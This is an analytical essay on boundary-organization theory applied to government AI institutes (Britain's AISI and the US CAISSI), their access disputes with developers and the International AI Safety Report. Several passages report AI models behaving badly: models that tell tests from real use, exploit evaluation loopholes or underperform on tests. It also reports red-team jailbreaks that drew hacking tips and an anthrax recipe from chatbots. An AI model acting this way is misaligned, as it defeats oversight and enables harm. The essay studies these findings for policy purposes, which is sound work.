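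Principals usually respond with monitoring and incentives. But a ministry that could monitor the tests well would hardly need the office, and incentives can make matters worse by leading an agent to serve a single principal too well. If the minister is eager to approve AI products, the staff may learn that favourable results lead to a bigger budget. The next government may then see the office as a tool of the last one and replace it.

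Now suppose AI companies pay half the cost, and the ministry has grown suspicious of their products. Each sponsor will look for signs that the office favours the other, sparing the other some of the monitoring. The office needs both payments, so it has a reason to produce work that neither sponsor can dismiss. Guston calls this solution "almost Madisonian", after James Madison, the American founder who wanted to balance interests against each other.

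Having two sponsors encourages an office to stay neutral only if both will tolerate some unwelcome findings. In an invented example, each sponsor will pay up to £4 million. If each cuts its payment in proportion to how far the reports lean towards the other side, completely one-sided reports bring in £4 million from one sponsor and nothing from the other. Reports halfway between the two positions bring in £2 million from each, so the office gains nothing by being balanced. But if each sponsor tolerates a moderate lean and cuts its payment by only a quarter, balanced reports bring in £6 million in total.

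Having sponsors on both sides helps keep a boundary organization fair only if their interests conflict. A ministry that has already bought a model and the company that sold it might both prefer not to hear about its faults. Even when the sponsors disagree, a report halfway between their positions may be wrong. If the companies claim that a fault occurs in 1 of 100 runs, the ministry suspects 9, and the true figure is 9, a compromise of 5 would offend neither side but would mislead readers. Balance between sponsors is a reason to expect fairness, but accuracy needs a separate check, such as review by outside scientists.

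### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Guston explains why an organization might be fair, but officials ignore plenty of fair advice. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) argues that information needs three qualities to influence a decision. People must see it as *credible*, meaning scientifically plausible and technically adequate; *salient*, meaning relevant to their choices; and *legitimate*, meaning produced by a process that is unbiased and fair to their interests.

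The researchers explain why all three matter with an example that begins with one scientist and one decision-maker, who only need to talk about which questions are relevant. If a second scientist arrives and disagrees with the first, the decision-maker has to judge which is more credible. If a second decision-maker arrives with different interests, both decision-makers will want to know who chose the questions and whether anyone considered their concerns.

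All three qualities depend on who is judging. Few officials can check an experiment themselves, so they judge its credibility by who took part, how they worked and whether the organization has been right before. Advice may also fail because it falls short on just one quality. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a scientific review meant for the countries in a biodiversity treaty, addressed questions that were of little interest to them, and they largely ignored it.

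An effort to raise one quality can lower another. Suppose an institute tests whether a model hides its mistakes, using an artificial office task that researchers designed on their own. Other researchers trust the result, but hospital officials don't see how it relates to hospital wards. The institute invites hospital managers and the model's developer to help design a new test, and they replace the office task with notes that nurses write at the end of a shift. The new test is more salient but less credible to outsiders, who suspect the developer of suggesting notes that its model handles well. If the institute then excludes the developer, it regains some credibility but loses legitimacy with a company that had no chance to correct errors about its own product.

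Doing the work in stages can reduce this conflict. In the US National Assessment of Climate Change, regional groups first helped decide what to study, and then a more selective group of experts did the analysis. The AI institute could likewise ask managers and developers to propose tasks, then have its own researchers choose some of them in private and run the test.

Sometimes involving more people raises all three qualities at once. Cash and colleagues studied groundwater in the US Great Plains, where farmers were pumping out water faster than rain replaced it. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state managers said what they wanted a computer model to test, such as the effect of limiting pumping or switching from corn to wheat. Federal scientists did the modelling and had other scientists review it, while local technicians measured the wells. A local water manager and a county agricultural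 adviser coordinated the work, and each was accountable to more than one group. In parts of Texas without such links, local managers were ready to regulate pumping but had no model they could use to persuade their voters or find out which rules would work.

This comparison supports the theory, but Nebraska and Texas may have differed in other ways that affected their water policies. Clark and his co-authors acknowledge that most of the evidence on boundary work comes from case studies of single local or national efforts, mainly in Europe and North America. The theory is also hard to test, because Cash and colleagues claim that there is a minimum level of each quality but don't say what it is, so any failure can be explained afterwards by saying that one of the qualities was too low. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the journal article from the same research programme,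 claims only that efforts are more likely to be effective when they raise these qualities together.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, an American body that funds and reviews research on air pollution, grew out of a dispute in the late 1970s between the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and car manufacturers over emissions standards and the science behind them. In 1977, Congress required the EPA to ban any new vehicle or part that threatened public health, and required manufacturers to prove that theirs did not. The manufacturers therefore had to produce safety evidence, which the EPA had little reason to trust. Charles Powers, an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, an EPA official, persuaded leaders on both sides to pay for an independent institute.

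According to Guston and colleagues, the EPA and the car industry each contributed about $3 million to a budget that stayed near $6 million for two decades. Both approve the members of the institute's board, which then acts independently. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, a former Watergate special prosecutor, and its members included the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs. The sponsors say what research they need, but the board makes the final choice of researchers.

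The institute also guards against hidden behavior by the researchers it funds. Their contracts define the work, and institute staff audit it regularly. When a project ends, a committee separate from the one that oversaw it examines the results, asks for outside reviews and writes a critique. This process checks the accuracy of the findings, which a balance between sponsors can't do. The institute publishes the critique with the researchers' own report, so a sponsor that dislikes a finding can see how well it stood up to criticism.

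In 1993, the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the institute and found that its research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness, which in Cash's terms made it more credible than salient. The safeguards probably caused some of the delay, because each project had to pass through so many stages. The academy advised the institute to improve its relations with its sponsors, look for funders outside the car industry, and worry less about equal contributions, so it evidently did not think that the institute's reputation depended on an exact split.

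By 2000, the institute had more sponsors and a larger board, and had begun to reanalyse existing data as well as fund new studies. That account comes from people close to the institute (an EPA employee wrote it, and Powers co-wrote the workshop report), so the academy's review is stronger evidence. The review suggests that two opponents can fund good science together, but it doesn't establish that either made better decisions as a result.

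### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) analysed highly technical policy questions for the US Congress. Democrats and Republicans both sat on its governing board and both used its work. Guston argues that this made neutrality the sensible strategy. In each study, OTA's staff worked through the parties' differences and produced results either party could use. By his account, OTA became a respected and politically neutral institution while other policy analysis organizations grew more partisan. A new Republican Congress still closed it in 1995, mainly to show fiscal discipline.

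Guston expects a successful boundary organization to please its two principals and remain stable against outside forces. His wording covers both the organization's survival and the balance of its advice under political pressure. OTA's closure is a counterexample to the claim about survival, but OTA still supports the claim about balance, because Guston does not suggest that bias brought it down.

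OTA and the Health Effects Institute may have fared differently because of who controlled their money. The EPA and the car industry had separate budgets, so neither could cut off all of the institute's funding. OTA's two principals, the parties in Congress, shared one budget, which the majority controlled after an election. Either party could complain about bias, but the majority could close the office without the minority's agreement. Having two principals protects an organization's survival only if each has independent power over it.

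OTA's neutrality may even have made it easier to close. Many people may admire an office that never helps either party win, but few may be willing to fight for its budget. This is a guess, though it would explain why OTA's good reputation did not save it.

Judging success by whether the principals are pleased is also somewhat circular. By that standard, a boundary organization that loses a principal's support no longer counts as successful, so no closure could disprove the claim that successful ones are stable. The claim would be more useful if it predicted which organizations will last from features observable beforehand, such as separate budgets. Guston and colleagues did not say they had tested it, and called their workshop a "plausibility probe".

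Neither OTA nor the Health Effects Institute quite matches the definition of a boundary organization. OTA answered to two political parties, and the Health Effects Institute answers to a regulator and an industry. Guston offers OTA only as an analogy for a body that answers to science and politics. Parties and companies can withdraw votes or money, but scientists as a group rarely control an adviser's budget. They can refuse to work for the adviser or criticise it in public, but these are weaker threats than losing votes or money if the adviser already has political support.

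### Where the concept fits badly

The concept fits international bodies less well than national ones. According to Guston and colleagues, studies of ozone negotiations suggest that people presume scientific information reflects the political interests of the country that produced it. An international body may therefore have to satisfy dozens of governments that distrust each other's scientists. Miller (2001) argued in *Hybrid Management* that the theory needed a new focus for global politics, and developed one using the body that gives scientific advice under the UN climate convention.

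Bernstein and Compagnon are more critical, arguing in *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* that the social spaces where scientists, policymakers and other interested groups deal with each other do not match the international organizations that scholars label boundary organizations. For example, an official chart might show an expert committee advising a council of governments, while the important arguments about evidence take place in national ministries. An analyst who studied only the committee would miss most of the boundary work.

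They also argue that politics is more likely to intrude on science than the reverse. This challenges Guston's claim that political intrusion into a boundary organization's science should not be worrying, largely because science intrudes on politics in return. If the intrusion is mostly political, the organization may keep its scientific staff and procedures while governments increasingly decide what it can conclude.

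Clark and colleagues offer a less drastic answer to the problem of fit. They studied an international research programme on farming at the edges of tropical forests and found six kinds of boundary work, more than earlier studies had led them to expect. Advising one minister required different arrangements from supporting a negotiation among many parties, especially when those parties relied on rival experts. On this view, an organization can work well at one kind of boundary and badly at another.

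Parker and Crona write about organizations with many audiences that want incompatible things. When only two sponsors disagree about a risk, both can sometimes accept a report that falls between their positions. But if an AI boundary organization finds a way to make a model ignore its safety training, researchers will want the full method so they can repeat the test, the security services will want it kept secret, the developer will want time to fix the fault, and consumer groups will want the product named at once. No compromise can satisfy all of them, so the organization has to disappoint somebody, and it will be tempted to disappoint whoever has the least power over it.

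Some organizations with several audiences still do useful work. Parker (2014), in *On Being All Things to All People*, reported that such organizations had a positive effect on the use of knowledge, and that decision-makers had more confidence in the information they received. Parker considered active facilitation the key to bridging different groups' interests. These findings are compatible with the objection, because an organization can be useful overall while repeatedly letting down the same audience.

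### A test for AI bodies

The theory and the two cases suggest six questions to ask about any body that works between AI researchers and a government, whether it is a state institute, an expert panel or a think tank.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do both sides use? | Researchers and officials rely on the same test, threshold or report | Officials receive a score that researchers would not defend |
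| Who does the work? | People from both sides take part, with staff who can mediate | Researchers write and officials only receive, or officials dictate and researchers only sign |
| Who can withdraw something the body needs? | At least two parties with opposed interests | One party, or several that want the same result |
| Could one party close it alone? | No, because it has separate sources of money or legal protection | Yes, in a single budget decision |
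| Who checks its accuracy? | Independent experts, who publish their criticism | Its sponsors, who negotiate the findings |
| Who doubts its credibility, salience or legitimacy? | Its staff know which group doubts it and why | Its staff cite only the approval of the group that pays them |

The question about withdrawal applies to model access as well as money. An AI company that pays AISI nothing can still limit what AISI learns by refusing it access to a model.

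## How do government AI institutes turn technical tests into advice?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has an American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which has had three names since 2023. Neither can legally require an AI company to hand over a model, so both depend on companies to give them access to models for testing. Both also answer to politicians, who have changed the institutes' names and what they work on.

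### One finding at AISI

In the spring of 2026, AISI's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and got it to give hacking tips. This took about six hours, according to a May 2026 article in The New York Times. The article also describes four of the institute's experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a recipe.

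AISI gets models before their release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, and the access a developer gives determines what the institute can learn. Evaluators can attack the ordinary product to measure how well its safeguards resist a determined user. They need a version without safeguards to find out what the model could do if those safeguards failed. Developers frequently supply such versions to the American institute, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

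After a successful attack, AISI shares the result with the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the newspaper that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". The technical details are the useful part for the company because it has a fault to repair.

A skilled team with its own software took six hours, but an official needs to know whether a criminal could do the same, whether the repair worked, and whether other models have the same weakness. AISI's staff have to answer from other tests and their own judgement. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also sets limits on their work. AISI's evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe", and the institute would not take responsibility for release decisions or determine regulation. In Pielke's terms, AISI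 is closest to a science arbiter, although it also chooses many of the questions it answers.

A senior official at a government AI institute can also advise the prime minister directly. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, previously held the adviser's job. An adviser who understands the tests can correct a minister who misreads them. But Leung's job at Number 10 also covered economic growth, so she was responsible both for finding faults in AI products and for helping Britain profit from them.

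AISI publishes only some of its results. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from general release because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. AISI was the only government organization outside the United States with access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. It shares much of its other research only with certain agencies and companies.

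Some secrecy is easy to justify, because nobody should publish working instructions for making anthrax, but it removes a check on accuracy. Outsiders can't criticise an AISI result they never see, whereas the Health Effects Institute publishes an independent critique with each study. AISI partly makes up for this by publishing many of its testing tools, including Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so other researchers can examine the method even when the findings are secret.

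The AI Security Institute (AISI) also funds research outside government. It says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants for work on solutions to AI risks. Its research areas include alignment and *control*, which means overseeing an AI system safely even if it is somewhat misaligned. The institute's description doesn't state what period the £15 million covers or how much is for alignment, so annual spending on alignment could be much smaller.

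In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, British commentators Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue that AISI should avoid overstretching its technical staff and focus on work only it can do, which they think excludes funding research. But the founding paper promised research that companies and universities were not pursuing, and grants are one way to get it done without hiring more people. Another drawback of grants is that researchers who depend on AISI's money may be slower to criticise its work.

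### Budgets, staff and powers

AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year. The £360 million reported in The New York Times is total government backing, not an annual budget. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British amount, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 report by the American news agency AP. The table combines these accounts with NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026.

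| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Inside NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department |
| Annual budget | £66 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams | Six small teams, none of them hiring |
| Leader in autumn 2026 | A permanent director | The head of NIST, as acting director |
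| Power to demand a model | None | None |

The American institute has a small budget, but by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that developers had not released. It can also draw on expertise from other agencies through TRAINS, a taskforce on AI and national security that had members from more than ten federal agencies by then, according to NIST. But AP reports that staff have left the institute, and losing people is harder to absorb with only a few small teams.

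AISI has difficulty competing with AI companies on pay. Apart from senior leaders, its staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, at considerable cost to himself. The sale removed a direct conflict of interest, but a subtler one remains for anyone who came from an AI company and might want to go back.

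### Are they boundary organizations?

Both institutes meet two of Guston's three criteria fairly well. AISI's Inspect is a boundary object, because researchers can build a test with it and officials can ask for the same test on two competing models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. The American institute's agreements with developers resemble Guston's "standardized packages", since they set terms for testing, research and sharing information. The American institute also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. NIST says the memorandum will support evaluations when the government is choosing AI products. A test result could then decide a purchase, which would be instrumental use.

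Guston also wanted people from both sides to take part, with professionals to mediate. AISI employs people from intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies, and its policy staff include people who have worked at Number 10. CAISI brings together software engineers, measurement specialists, and experts on cyber and biological security. Both staffs are mixed, though they lean towards security. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, told AP that the Trump administration's focus on national security overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

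Neither institute meets the remaining criterion of distinct lines of accountability to science and to politics. AISI is part of a ministry, and CAISI reports directly to NIST's director, according to its careers page. AISI's founding paper said the institute would consult expert communities and ask for views on its research plans, but advisers cannot block a decision. No outside body of scientists appoints AISI's leaders or controls part of its budget.

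AISI's researchers have informal leverage over it. They could earn far more elsewhere, so they can afford to leave if ministers start dictating conclusions, and AISI would struggle to replace them. This threat protects the quality of the work only if the staff care more about that quality than about staying in government. Resignations would also damage the institute the staff were trying to protect.

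### Developers as a third principal

In Guston's theory, a boundary organization has two principals, one on each side of the boundary. AI developers are a third principal for AISI and CAISI because they control the models both institutes need and can withhold them.

Developers also get help with safety in return. AISI says it supports their safety-related decisions, and Davies's team finds faults that the companies then repair. The companies couldn't easily do some of this work themselves, since only governments can run tests that require secret knowledge of weapons or intelligence. The American institute's official task is to be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. When the institute's position looked weak in 2026, OpenAI told administration officials that it was important to preserve the institute's power, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security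 Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

Developers are arguably AISI's principals as well as the subjects of its tests, because AISI needs their goodwill to do its job. It is roughly in the position of a health inspector whom restaurants could turn away, or admit only on the days and to the rooms they chose. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers don't receive information about how companies train and create their top models. AISI says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, which may mean that it learns something about their methods without seeing the details.

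The arrangement gives an institute a reason to be lenient with developers, but the published record doesn't suggest that AISI has been. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, though a finding about every model doesn't put any one company at a disadvantage. A better test of AISI's independence would be a finding that embarrassed one company just before an important launch. Outsiders also wouldn't know if AISI softened its private advice to avoid losing access.

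Having several developers to ask helps the institutes. If OpenAI lends its models and Anthropic refuses, Anthropic has to explain why, and the institute still has something to test. Developers can also turn to independent evaluation firms, which the heads of both companies have promoted. The companies can limit these firms' access and end their services. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, asked AP what role government testing has if companies can hire their own evaluators.

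Guston expected principals with opposed interests to keep an agent fair. The British government's interests are only partly opposed to the developers', because it wants AI companies to invest in Britain. On 14 February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced a new focus for AISI and a partnership with Anthropic to improve public services and support growth, both in the same release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A minister can want both honest tests and a good relationship with the company, but a damaging result would be awkward for both principals, the government and the company.

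### The dispute over access in 2026

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a successor to the model that AISI had tested in April, without giving AISI access. This was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic's announcement said that only a set of American organizations had access and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to others.

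In a letter that month to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, De Zoete wrote that no organization outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. By his account, AISI had missed one model but still had good access to others.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the problem was wider, and that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier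 model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

The official's statement is compatible with AISI's early access to Astra if American evaluators had tested that model first. It is less clear whether the request explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it does, and Anthropic's remark about working with the US government is consistent with that explanation. But Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and the Financial Times had earlier quoted British officials who saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

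The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the report without confirmation from the president's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. LBC, citing the Telegraph, credited the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Narayan then announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, but the only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico's report had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Google example doesn't establish that those two companies had resumed sharing their models.

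Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI regained access after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days from the model's launch. Either period is long for an institute whose best-known findings came out in six days.

The dispute revealed a source of control over an institute that doesn't appear in its contract with a developer. The US government has no formal authority over AISI and contributes nothing to its budget, but it could still restrict AISI's work by asking two American companies for a favour. Working with several developers gives an institute little protection when one government can influence most of them. Narayan acknowledged the weakness, telling reporters that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as The Indian Express reported.

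That week Andy Burnham, the prime minister, was at the United Nations offering Britain as an "honest broker" in setting global standards for AI. He meant a country that mediates between others, whereas Pielke's honest broker is an adviser who sets out the options. But a mediator also needs its own evidence, and Britain's had just turned out to depend on one of the countries it hoped to mediate between.

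### What changed when the names changed

Britain's institute began as the AI Safety Institute, and its founding paper listed four priorities for testing: *dual-use capabilities*, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons; harm to society, including bias, discrimination and damage to democracy; the security of the systems; and loss of human control over them. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to work with the Home Office on research into criminal uses of AI.

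Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", but the institute dropped bias and discrimination, which its founding paper had included. Much of the work did stay the same. AISI still studies alignment, loss of control and how AI can influence people, and in 2025 it published research on chatbots that swing political opinions.

The American institute's first renaming also combined strong words with continuity. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the institute's main role as more or less the same. It continued to test models, make voluntary agreements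 and run the TRAINS taskforce. But its new instructions included guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. Those advocacy aims fit badly with neutral testing.

The larger changes came in 2026, and the government announced few of them. In April, days after a former Anthropic researcher became CAISI's director, the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor left after a few months. On 2 June, Trump signed an order directing the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while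 the government implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models for the government.

Companies objected, and so did a senator from the president's own party. In *CAISI Letter*, the Republican Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. The halt wasn't complete, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. One assessment isn't enough to establish a policy, but the administration has the least to lose by publishing findings on Chinese models.

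The institute's latest name follows an order from late September 2026, in which Trump told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order applies the term to the same technologies that federal law already defines as AI. Apart from the change from "AI" to "SI", CAISSI's six official tasks are almost word for word the ones CAISI received in June 2025, as printed in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*.

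Two weeks after that order, on 12 October, CNA carried a Reuters report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told AP that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Cairncross lost his job soon afterwards, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, so the staff may answer to somebody else.

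| Date | What the government said | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025, UK | "Security" replaces "Safety", and the work "won't change" | Bias leaves the remit, a crime team joins, and most research continues |
| June 2025, US | CAISI will put innovation ahead of "censorship and regulations" | Testing continues and TRAINS grows |
| June 2026, US | No public announcement of a halt to CAISI's reports | Testing continues in private, and publication mostly stops |
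| September 2026, US | "Super Intelligence" replaces "Artificial Intelligence" | The six tasks stay almost the same |
| October and November 2026, US | No formal announcement of a move to the White House | Staff reportedly get a second, informal set of bosses |

The American institute was renamed twice with little change to its testing, but an unannounced instruction cut most of the public off from its results. The evidence for that instruction and for the new reporting lines comes mainly from anonymous officials, some of whom probably had a side in the dispute. It is easier to verify that the institute published almost no new reports, which members of Congress began asking about in August.

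The rules for testing have also become less public. In August the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them.

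### The case for these institutes and the case against

Defenders can argue that these institutes give governments their own expertise. Without one, a minister who wants to know what a new model can do has to ask the company that sells it. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Defenders can also justify the institutes' confidentiality, because a developer is more likely to lend an unreleased model with its safeguards off to a body that can keep secrets. They can add that the institutes started quickly. AISI and its American counterpart began testing within a year or two of their creation, while a law giving them powers might have taken longer to pass and might have described models that were already obsolete.

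Some defenders of the move towards the White House told AP that it could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. A finding is more salient when the person who made it works near the president, but it may be less credible to everyone else, since critics fear that officials could alter or mute results to suit the technology industry.

The critics' basic complaint is that the arrangement has no guarantees. Ministers can narrow an institute's remit with a press release, developers can withhold models, and officials can stop publication with a private instruction. AP contrasts this with car safety in the United States, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. Neither AI institute can set binding standards, so companies can ignore their advice.

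Parliament could answer part of this complaint by passing a law that gives AISI a permanent remit, protects its right to publish, and requires companies to submit models before selling them in Britain. But developers might then do only what the law required and stop sharing the information they now volunteer. The law would also be of limited use if the US government banned the export of a model, or if a company chose not to sell it in Britain. So it would protect AISI from British ministers more reliably than it would guarantee access to American models.

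Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access to models. They want it to help build a British industry of independent testers, support government purchasing, and study how countries or companies could verify each other's claims about AI. This work would make AISI more useful during another dispute. AISI can also test released models without a special agreement, and anyone can download and examine an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2. But testing after release can't warn officials in advance, and some models never reach the public. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to organizations it had approved, so AISI could not have tested it through an ordinary account.

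## What do international scientific assessments of AI add?

In international scientific assessments, experts from many countries review the published research together and publish their conclusions. A government AI institute can test models that outsiders never see, but it answers to one government and keeps many of its findings private. Two international assessments now cover AI. The International AI Safety Report began after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the United Nations appointed its own scientific panel in February 2026. Like the government institutes, neither can require developers to provide their models.

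### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for a shared account of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the resulting report. Bengio (2025) presented the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report*, as the work of 96 experts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced the second with more than 100 experts, including a writing team of over 30.

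Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A complete draft then goes to senior advisers, civil society groups, companies and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. In 2026 the companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate", so a company or government can object to a sentence but has no formal power to remove it.

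Staff at AISI and at Mila, a research institute in Montreal that Bengio advises, run the secretariat. The 2026 edition lists nine people from AISI and five from Mila. The British government owns its copyright, but Bengio thanked the government in 2025 for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence. Ministers therefore don't control the findings, but they could make the next edition much harder to produce by withdrawing their staff.

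The clearest sign of a state's support is whether it nominates someone to the advisory panel. Thirty countries did so for the 2025 edition, along with the European Union, the UN and the OECD. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries. The one missing is the United States, which had nominated a Commerce Department official for the 2025 edition. China nominated someone both times, and Russia appears on neither list. The report has lost a formal link to the government with the most influence over the leading AI companies, although this doesn't prove that the US government opposes the report, and many of the writers work at American universities.

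Contributors to the 2025 edition wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Both editions carry a disclaimer that the text may not match the views of any particular contributor, including Bengio. The writers deal with some disagreements by giving a range. For example, the 2026 edition treats a slowdown, continued growth at present rates and a dramatic acceleration as plausible paths for progress up to 2030. Bengio and colleagues also added scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which give officials something more definite to plan around. A range is an honest way to report disagreement, but an official can't tell from it whether the experts are evenly split or only one disagreed with the rest.

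Neither edition recommends policies. This makes cooperation easier, because governments that want different laws can still use the same account of the evidence. It also keeps the writers from making value judgements, such as how much risk to accept. Pielke would probably call the writers science arbiters. Bengio tries to keep his roles as chair and researcher separate in public. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the 2026 launch, he said as chair that slow progress on safeguards "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He spoke as a researcher when he argued that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement, though readers may not notice the difference.

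The writers still influence the agenda by choosing what to cover. The 2025 edition discussed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The 2026 edition left these out to focus on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because other bodies were already assessing the broader concerns. An official who reads only the 2026 edition could conclude, without having seen any argument for it, that loss of control matters more than a biased benefits system.

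### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote for officials who face what they call the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Officials who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

The better choice depends partly on how soon good evidence will arrive. In an invented example, a department suspects a fault in an AI system. There is a 20% chance that the fault is real, and if it is, it will do £100 million of damage. A safeguard available today costs £10 million and would prevent 80% of that damage. Acting now therefore has an expected cost of £14 million, which is £10 million for the safeguard plus 20% of the £20 million of damage it would not prevent.

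Now suppose the department waits. If evidence arrives in time and the fault is real, it pays £10 million for a safeguard that works perfectly. If the fault isn't real, it pays nothing, so the expected cost with timely evidence is £2 million. If the evidence comes too late, the expected cost is 20% of £100 million, or £20 million. Waiting is cheaper on average whenever the chance of timely evidence is better than one in three. If a hurried rule proved hard to repeal and cost £20 million instead of £10 million, waiting would be cheaper on average even if the evidence were certain to come too late.

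An assessment can help officials estimate some of these numbers. The 2026 edition reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. This lowers the chance that waiting will produce good evidence in time. The edition also reports that in 2025 several developers, without proof that their models were dangerous, released them with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

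Deciding in advance what evidence would justify action can soften the dilemma. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw praised "if-then" commitments, in which a developer might promise to add a particular safeguard if a test finds a particular ability. This postpones the expense of the safeguard until there is a reason for it, and avoids months of argument about what to do. But the promise is of little use if the model detects the test and underperforms on it.

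### What governments gain and lose by approving the text

The Safety Report can include a finding that a government dislikes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments more control. Scientists write its long reports, and governments accept the chapters without editing each sentence. But delegates go through the short summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists in the room, and try to agree on every statement. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters, but they can't force the delegates to keep a sentence or a chart.

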